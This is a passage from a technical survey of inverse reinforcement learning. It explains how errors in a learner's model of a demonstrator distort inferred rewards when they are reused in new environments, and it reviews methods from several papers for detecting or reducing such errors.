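where θ₂ is that angle and σ is a constant that depends on the problem. Earlier work asked only whether θ₂ was above zero, which is enough for a learner that knows both policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show with an example why it isn't enough for a learner with limited data.

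Their example has a good state, worth 1 per step, and a bad state, worth 0. In one source environment, actions have no effect on where the agent goes. In the other, a single action in a single state changes the odds by a small amount. An expert behaves almost identically in these environments whether it likes the good state or hates it, so the exact opposite of the true reward fits nearly perfectly. Now let the agent stay in the bad state as long as it wants or leave for the good state, where it will remain forever. It should leave 79% of the time at each step, but with the opposite reward it leaves only 4% of the time. The total discounted loss is 4.81. (The formula that the paper prints for this target describes a different environment, where the loss would be about 1.1, but the reported 4.81 matches this one.)

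The bound for two experts is also very loose. With an entropy weight of 1, rewards of up to 1, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, two of the factors that multiply ε̂ already come to more than 10¹⁷. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are worst-case and tend to be large.

The angle was still a good guide in their experiment, a 6-by-6 grid where wind could push the agent off course. One expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. When the wind was stronger, the two environments differed more, and the inferred reward did better in a south wind and on a grid with rearranged controls. The method needed a lot of data, and the researchers used between 1,000 and a million trajectories from each expert.

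These results assume that the learner knows the transition models and the discount factor. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow for experts who fall short of soft-optimal behaviour. The shortfall enters the bound in the same place as ε̂, so the same large constants multiply it, and more demonstrations don't reduce it. An error in the learner's transition model adds further distortion, and the angle between source and target doesn't indicate how much.

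### When a modelling error cancels, shrinks or reverses a choice

In the earlier example, a risky action reaches a goal worth 10 half the time, but the learner's model assumed that it always succeeds. The learner therefore inferred either that the goal is worth 5, or that the goal is worth 10 and the action has a penalty of 5. Suppose the success rate in the target environment is p, and the planner uses the correct p. The risky action is then worth 10p, but the planner values it at 5p under the first inferred reward and at 10p − 5 under the second.

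If the error is in the goal's value, it shrinks as success becomes less likely, so at p = 0.1 the planner is off by only 0.5. If the error is an invented penalty, the planner is off by 5 at every success rate. We can't tell from the demonstrator's choices which pattern to expect.

The error changes the planner's choice only when the alternative's value lies between the risky action's true value and the planner's estimate of it. Suppose the alternative is worth 2. The risky action is better whenever p is above 0.2, but a planner that values the goal at 5 takes it only when p is above 0.4, and can lose up to 2 by choosing the alternative. With the invented cost, the planner chooses the alternative until p reaches 0.7 and can lose up to 5.

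The error can also cancel completely when the planner keeps the learner's wrong model and the change affects something else, as when option C began to fail and B kept its delay. It also cancels when the same error applies to every outcome. If all the available goals lie behind the same risky step, the learner halves all their values, which changes no decision. A wrong discount factor is also harmless if every outcome has the same delay in the source.

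### Five errors compared

The table shows whether each error can cause harm on its own. It assumes that the learner uses the Boltzmann model with unlimited data and would recover the reward up to scale if it made no error. It also assumes that the planner maximises reward and that nobody has noticed the error, so the planner uses the correct new values for whatever has changed and keeps the learner's model for everything else.

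| Error | In the source | New start | New transition probabilities | Action removed | Action added or state opened | New discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong temperature | No | No | No | No | Only if its reward is set separately | No |
| Best action most common, but mistakes have the wrong odds | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learner's transition model | No | No | Yes | Yes, if it was a later option | Yes | Yes |
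| Demonstrator's false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learner's discount factor | No | No | Yes, if delays change | Yes, if it was a later option | Yes | Yes |

A wrong temperature only rescales the reward. This is harmless unless an engineer enters a new option's reward in true units, because the inferred rewards are on a different scale.

A demonstrator who takes the best action most often reveals it in every state, so the learned reward causes no loss in the source environment or from a new starting state. The losses came when the best option disappeared or began to fail, and a new discount factor can also cause them. Suppose the best option is worth 11.1 and arrives one step late, so that at a discount factor of 0.9 it is worth 10. The other two options, worth 9 and 0, arrive at once. If the factor falls to 0.5, the late option is worth only 5.6 and the demonstrator should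 take the 9. The learner that saw her choose the other two options equally often by mistake values the 9 at zero, so its planner still chooses the late option and loses 3.4.

If a learner has the wrong transition model or discount factor and plans with the same mistake in the source environment, it makes the right choice in every state, so changing the start state is harmless too. The examples of the risky action and the delayed B show the effects of changing the transition probabilities and the delays.

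Removing an action is harmless for these learners if the action was an alternative in the choice they misread, but not if it came later. Suppose a risky action leads, half the time, to a choice between two prizes, worth 10 and 4, while a safe action is worth 1. A learner that thinks the risky action always succeeds infers prizes of 5 and −1, because it gets the difference between them right but their level wrong. If the larger prize is no longer available, the risky action is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2, but the planner values it at −1 and chooses the safe action. A learner that wrongly assumes no discounting makes the same mistake if the prizes arrive one step later and the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.5.

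A learner that is wrong about delays can fail when the discount factor changes. Suppose a reward of 10 arrives after two steps, but the learner's transition model says it arrives after one. At a discount factor of 0.9, the reward is worth 8.1 at the start, so the learner infers that it is worth 9 on arrival. If the factor falls to 0.5, the planner values the reward at 4.5 at the start, when it is really worth 2.5, and wrongly turns down an immediate reward of 4. A new discount factor can also hurt a learner that assumed the wrong discount factor, as in the earlier example of the delayed B.

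Of these errors, only a false belief can do harm before the environment changes, because the planner repeats the demonstrator's mistake. A new starting point, a new discount factor or a missing action doesn't correct this error unless it removes one of the options the demonstrator ranked wrongly. New transition probabilities can cause further losses, as in the example of the overconfident demonstrator.

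A new action can lead to a familiar outcome with a different probability or after a different delay. For every error except a wrong temperature, adding such an action can therefore be as harmful as changing the transition probabilities.

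## Exposing and reducing the error before the reward is reused

A learner with a wrong model can reproduce a demonstrator's behaviour perfectly in the environment where it watched her, so more demonstrations from that environment won't reveal the mistake. Demonstrations from a second environment often reveal it, because a reward that compensates for the error in the first environment usually predicts the wrong behaviour in the second.

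### Watching the same person somewhere else

A demonstrator with a discount factor of 0.5 can have C, worth 2, immediately or B, worth 3, one step later. A learner that assumes a factor of 0.9 infers that B is worth 1.67. This value exactly predicts her choices as long as B arrives one step later.

If B now arrives at once, the learner predicts log-odds of 1.67 − 2 = −0.33 for B over C, so when she picks one of the two, it expects her to pick B 42% of the time. Her actual log-odds are 3 − 2 = 1, so she picks B 73% of the time. After about 15 such choices, her behaviour will typically be 20 times more probable under the true values than under the learner's.

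The same check works in general. If a soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1 has the same reward r(s,a) in two environments, that reward must satisfy both

r(s,a) = log π₁(a|s) + V₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s'|s,a)V₁(s') and

r(s,a) = log π₂(a|s) + V₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s'|s,a)V₂(s').

Setting the right-hand sides equal removes the reward and leaves |S||A| equations, one for each state and action. The unknowns are the 2|S| values of V₁ and V₂. One of them can be fixed arbitrarily, because adding a constant to the reward shifts both value functions without affecting behaviour. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 100 equations and 39 remaining unknowns, so a wrong model would pass the test only if it happened to satisfy 61 extra conditions. With two actions, there is only one extra condition, so the test is much weaker.

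This count assumes that the demonstrator has at least two actions to choose from in every state. A state with a single action adds two unknowns but only one equation. In the example with B, the demonstrator has only one action while she waits, so the learner's error can persist. If the learner can also assign a penalty to choosing B, it can infer a penalty of 12 and a value of 15 on arrival. These values fit both the late B, since 0.9 × 15 − 12 = 1.5, and the immediate B, since 15 − 12 = 3.

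A third environment, where B arrives two steps late, shows that this explanation is wrong. The learner predicts that B is worth 0.81 × 15 − 12 = 0.15 to her, but she values it at 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. Across the three environments, B's value at the moment of choice is 3, 1.5 and 0.75, and only a model with a discount factor of 0.5 and no cost fits all three.

### Errors that pass the test

A wrong temperature, which does no harm of its own after transfer, passes in every environment because the same rescaled reward fits everywhere. (If she is more careful in one environment than in the other, the test can fail.)

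An error also passes if the second environment changes something unrelated to it, as when C began to fail but B kept its delay.

Comparing the rewards inferred in different environments can fail to expose a demonstrator's false beliefs, even when the relevant probabilities change. The overconfident demonstrator treats a 50% chance of success as 90%, which led the learner to infer that a goal worth 10 was worth 18. If the chance in a second environment is 25% and she believes it is 45%, the learner again infers 18, since 0.45 × 10 / 0.25 = 18, and the matching results look like confirmation. But if success becomes certain and she knows it, she will value the goal at 10, not the 18 the learner predicts. The most revealing test environments therefore have certain, immediate outcomes, which leave the demonstrator little to be wrong about.

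A failed test shows that something is wrong without identifying the error. The test can fail even when the learner is right about the dynamics, the discount factor and how the person chooses. For example, the commuter's bus ride was worth 8 on average before the roadworks and 3 afterwards, so no single reward of the form r(s,a) fits both periods. The learner can avoid this by treating punctual and late arrivals as separate states.

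With limited data, no reward fits two environments exactly, even under a perfect model. A mismatch due to chance shrinks as the learner collects more demonstrations, but one due to a wrong model levels off above zero.

### When two environments determine the reward

Cao and colleagues prove that if two environments differ in the right way, either no reward fits a soft-optimal demonstrator's behaviour in both or exactly one does, up to a constant. The test relies on the first possibility, but they focus mainly on the second because they assume that the learner knows the transition models, the discount factors and the temperature.

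The condition on the two environments is hard to check directly, so *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an equivalent one that a computer can check. The test uses a matrix formed by placing I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side for each action and stacking the results, where I is the identity matrix. The behaviour identifies the reward up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, the number of unknowns that matter. In 100 randomly generated problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as required. On a grid of 100 cells, having moves go to a random neighbouring cell 20% of the time in one environment and 40% in the other was enough to identify the reward up to a constant.

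Small errors in the transition probabilities can change the rank of the stacked matrix, so two environments that reveal the same things about the reward may appear to reveal different things. The paper therefore gives a safety margin. If each estimated transition matrix is within ε of the true one, the stacked matrix's second-smallest singular value (a measure of how close it is to losing rank) must exceed ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. With five actions and a larger discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.8ε. Passing this check shows that the true environments differ enough, but it doesn't limit how far errors in the probabilities distort the inferred reward.

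Some parts of a reward remain hidden however many environments the learner uses. Suppose the weather changes regardless of what anyone does. A person's choices then can't affect how much sunshine she gets, so the learner can't infer from them whether she likes it. The paper proves that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward when the environment contains such a variable. The missing preference matters for transfer only if the planner can influence the weather it experiences, for example through a new action that lets it move somewhere sunnier.

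The paper therefore gives another rank condition for a less demanding requirement, that every reward fitting the observed experts gives the right policy in one particular new environment. This requirement is met exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would reveal nothing more about the reward. On a windy grid with 400 states, observing four experts who faced different wind patterns was enough to plan correctly for other wind patterns, even though the reward was still not fully identified.

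A second experiment used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. The stacked matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The behaviour of two experts facing mild productivity shocks was still enough to predict behaviour under shocks at least 15 times larger. When the researchers assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, the same two experts' behaviour identified it exactly.

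These results address ambiguity, so they don't protect against a wrong model. The learner that inferred 18 in two environments reached a unique but wrong answer. The paper shows that its results hold for a wider class of noisy behaviour than soft-optimality, but leaves open whether that class describes people any better.

### Choosing where to ask for demonstrations

A robotics lab can easily change an object's friction or weight, but each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues therefore study a learner that chooses, in each round, which of a fixed set of environments the expert should demonstrate in. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the learner has to infer the weights.

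For each environment, the learner calculates how strongly a change in each direction of the weights would alter the expert's behaviour. If a change would alter nothing, as with potential shaping or rewards in unreachable states, demonstrations there say nothing about it. The learner adds up the information from all the demonstrations so far, then works out how much each environment could reveal about the directions it knows least about. Call this quantity the information gain g(P). The key step in the analysis is the bound

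regret in environment P ≤ g(P) × β²,

where β measures the remaining uncertainty about the weights and is the same for every environment. The environment with the most left to reveal is thus also the one with the largest bound on regret, so the learner asks for the next demonstration there.

The information gain depends on the true reward, which is unknown to the learner, so the learner first visits all the environments in turn until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice of environment. After n rounds, the largest regret in any available environment is of order 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, if this warm-up phase takes at most half the rounds and the expert doesn't give too many demonstrations per round. The error in the weights shrinks only as 1/√n, but a soft-optimal policy varies smoothly with the reward, so the regret depends on the square of that error.

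This rate depends on the number of directions in the reward that the environments can reveal, not on how many environments are available. If a learner instead cycles through all the environments, its guarantee gets worse as their number grows, because it may collect most of its demonstrations in environments that add no new information about the reward.

The largest gain appeared in a test with 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals of unknown value. A version that chose environments actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. The claim that the method needs up to five times fewer demonstrations comes from this result. The theorem covers a version that spent a third of its demonstrations on a warm-up, and that version caught up with the fully active one only after about 60 demonstrations.

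The benefit also depends on how evenly diverse the environments are. In the tests on random MDPs described earlier, the worst regret after training on unevenly diverse environments was 0.126 with active choice from the start, 0.136 with active choice after a warm-up and 0.196 when the learner visited the environments in turn. With uniformly diverse environments, the three methods hardly differed.

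The learner often chose mazes in which every goal was walled off. A soft-optimal expert who cannot reach any goal wanders at random, from which the learner infers that all the cells she can reach are worth the same. A person in such a maze might search for a way out or give up, and the learner would misread either as a preference for certain cells. The environments that are most informative under a behavioural model can therefore be ones where the model describes people poorly.

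### What the guarantee for imperfect experts assumes

An appendix to the same paper covers experts who do not fit the learner's model. These experts cause extra error that no number of demonstrations can remove, but the learned reward still transfers about as well as the expert performs, apart from the usual error from limited data.

This depends on a strong assumption. Villin and colleagues assume that a single reward, close to the true one, makes the expert exactly soft-optimal under the learner's model in every available environment, so the model would pass the test from the start of this section. The learner with the wrong discount factor doesn't meet this assumption, because it needs B to be worth 1.67 when B is late and 3 when B is immediate.

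The assumption covers an expert whose temperature differs from the one the learner assumes, since a rescaled reward explains her behaviour everywhere. But the rescaled reward must be very close to the true one. For demonstrations of 20 steps, with a temperature of 1 and a separate weight for every state and action, the two must be within about 0.0024 in Euclidean distance, counting only the part of the reward that behaviour can reveal. If that part of the true reward has length 1, the assumed temperature can be wrong by only about 0.25%.

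The active method collects data that could expose a wrong model, but it searches for the reward that fits best overall without checking whether any reward fits well. A learner could add this check by predicting the expert's behaviour in each new environment before she demonstrates there.

### Letting the reward depend only on the state

When a second environment isn't available, a learner can instead restrict the form of the reward. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let it depend only on the current state. Their classifier's score has the form

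g(s) + γh(s') − h(s),

where g is the reward they keep and h absorbs the potential shaping. In a deterministic environment where the true reward also depends only on the state, ideal training makes g equal to the true reward plus a constant, and h equal to the value function plus a constant.

The restriction works because shaping normally changes the rewards of different actions by different amounts. A shaping term can depend on the state alone only if every action available in a state leads to the same expected potential. Fu and colleagues assume that a chain of links connects all the states, where two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state. They conclude that the potential must be constant, so the learned reward is correct under any dynamics.

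Cao and colleagues point out that this condition isn't always sufficient. If there is only one action, for example, the agent may be able to reach every state, but its behaviour reveals nothing. Their exact condition is that only constant functions of the next state have the same expected value under every action.

In the experiments, a state-only reward did much better after transfer. In a maze task, the researchers moved a wall between training and testing. Only the state-only version of the method consistently reached the goal, while rewards that could depend on the action led the agent along the old route, which was now blocked. In another task, the researchers shrank and disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot after training. The state-only reward taught it to crawl forwards with a score of 130, compared with −59 for a copied policy. Training on the true reward gave 316, so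 even the best learned reward achieved less than half that score.

Restricting the reward to states prevents the learner from attaching a spurious penalty to an action, as it did in the robust algorithm of Viano and colleagues. But people also care about how they reach a state, and a state-only reward cannot represent this unless the state includes how they got there.

Suppose someone takes the lift to the east landing because the stairs to the west landing would take 2 units of effort. She values the landings equally, but a learner whose reward depends only on the state infers that she prefers the east landing by 2. In a building where the stairs lead east and the lift leads west, a planner with this reward takes the stairs, although she would take the lift. On a simulated running robot in its original environment, a state-only reward scored 892, while a reward that could also depend on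 the action scored 1,839. The difference was much smaller on the other three benchmark tasks.

### A test within one environment

Cao and colleagues also work out when a state-only reward can explain the observed behaviour at all. For a soft-optimal demonstrator at temperature 1, there must be a value function V such that, for every state s and action a,

log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a₀)] V(s'),

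where a₀ is any fixed reference action. With 20 states and 5 actions, this gives 80 equations and 19 unknowns that matter. A wrong transition model will usually have no solution, so the learner can detect it without a second environment, provided that the true reward really depends only on the state.

A wrong discount factor always passes this test. If V solves the equations with the true factor γ, then (γ/γ̂)V solves them with the assumed factor γ̂. Putting this solution into the formula for the reward gives

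r̂(s) = r(s) + (γ/γ̂ − 1)V(s).

The inferred reward is thus the true one plus a fraction of each state's value in the source environment. If the true discount factor is 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.99, it subtracts 9% of each state's value from its reward. A state worth 50 because it leads to a goal gets a reward that is 4.5 too low. If the goal is moved, this false penalty remains, and the planner avoids the state for no reason. Demonstrations with the goal in a new place could reveal the error, because the state values would change, and the false penalties would change with them.

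### Combining data from the source and the target

Hao and colleagues address a different error, which arises while estimating the reward. In the ordinary two-step approach, three errors directly affect the target values: error in the source's estimated transition probabilities, error in the target's, and a fitting error, the amount by which the learner's solution fails to satisfy its own source equation.

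The coupled estimator, the joint method described earlier, removes the direct effect of the fitting error. For example, suppose a value x should satisfy x = 2 + 0.9x, so that x = 20, but the fitting procedure stops at 19. Putting 19 into the equation leaves a gap of 2 + 0.9 × 19 − 19 = 0.1. Dividing this gap by 1 − 0.9 gives 1, the missing amount. Solving the two environments together builds a correction like this into the target equation.

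The correction cannot detect a wrong equation. If the true discount factor in this example is 0.5, x should be 4, but the correction still moves the estimate from 19 to 20. The method also assumes that the expert is soft-optimal, and the correction cannot detect when she isn't. Errors in the source transition probabilities also remain in the coupled estimate. More data reduces them if they come from sampling, but not if the expert believed in different probabilities.

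A test of the method used a simulator of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with 128 states and 8 combinations of treatments. The target environment differed from the source in how patients responded. The data consisted of 2,500 simulated treatment episodes from the source and 25,000 from the target. At the lowest target temperature, the coupled method reduced the mean squared error in the target state values from 83.4 to 6.7, but regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168. The more accurate estimates made little difference to the planner, which chose nearly the same treatments with either method.

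A third variant learns a correction to the two-step solution. It estimated the target values about as well as the coupled method, but its reward error was 18.6, compared with 5.6 for the two-step method and 4.8 for the coupled one. A method can therefore do well in the target it was fitted to while producing a worse reward to reuse elsewhere.

### Learning how a person makes mistakes

All of these methods assume a fixed model of how the demonstrator chooses. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn that model from data as well. They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. A learner that allows only for random mistakes cannot distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who didn't mind finishing late.

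"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" treats a person's behaviour as the output of a planning procedure that takes an environment and a reward as inputs, and trains a neural network to imitate that procedure. In one version, the learner first trains the network on demonstrations of tasks with known rewards. It then keeps the network fixed and adjusts the reward for each new task until the network predicts the person's behaviour. In the other version, no rewards are known, and the learner estimates the planning procedure and the rewards together while favouring procedures that are close to optimal. Reddy, Dragan and Levine also used tasks with known rewards, in their case to infer what people believe about the effects of their actions.

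The demonstrators were simulated agents on small grids. They included naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, agents that overestimated or underestimated the chance that their moves would succeed, and agents that planned only a few steps ahead. Learning the planning procedure could give better rewards than assuming the wrong bias. But the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss far outweighed the gain from learning the bias. Shah and colleagues recommended combining learning from data with existing knowledge of human biases for the foreseeable future.

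Part of this result reflects the networks available in 2019, and according to the paper, the approach should improve with better ones. A bias could also help a learner that models it correctly, as in simulations by Chan and colleagues. In one example, a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the learner can't tell from her choice which one is. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward.

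### Why simplicity does not separate preferences from mistakes

As Shah and colleagues explain, any reward is compatible with any behaviour if the planning procedure can be anything. For example, a randomly chosen reward fits the observed behaviour perfectly when paired with a procedure that ignores its input and always produces that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved this limit in 2018, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, and neither a better network nor more data from the same environment would overcome it.

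Skalse and Abate report that, according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, a learner that looks for the simplest combination of reward and planning procedure will always find some degenerate solutions acceptable. Someone who perfectly maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who perfectly minimises its negative, and the second description is hardly longer than the first. If the learner chose the second description, a planner that maximised the inferred reward would do the worst possible thing.

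Preferring simpler explanations can also lead to the wrong one. The overconfident demonstrator values the goal at 10 and thinks a 50% chance is 90%, but it is shorter to say that she values the goal at 18 and knows the odds.

Watching a person in more environments helps only in part. Shah and colleagues assume that a person plans the same way in similar environments, which counts against a planning procedure that just replays one fixed behaviour. They note that this is a strong assumption, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks. It also doesn't rule out the reversed explanation, that the person minimises the negative of the reward, because this produces the same behaviour as maximising the reward in every environment.

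One proposed reply to the impossibility result is to add information that behaviour cannot supply, such as the assumption that people are close to optimal. With this assumption, the learner can reject the reversed explanation, but it also becomes more likely to conclude that the overconfident demonstrator knows the odds and values the goal at 18.

Tasks with known rewards avoid that problem, because they can show that she overrates her chances. But correcting for this is valid only if she misjudges the new task in the same way. Someone also has to state the reward, which is easy for a game but much harder for something like good driving.
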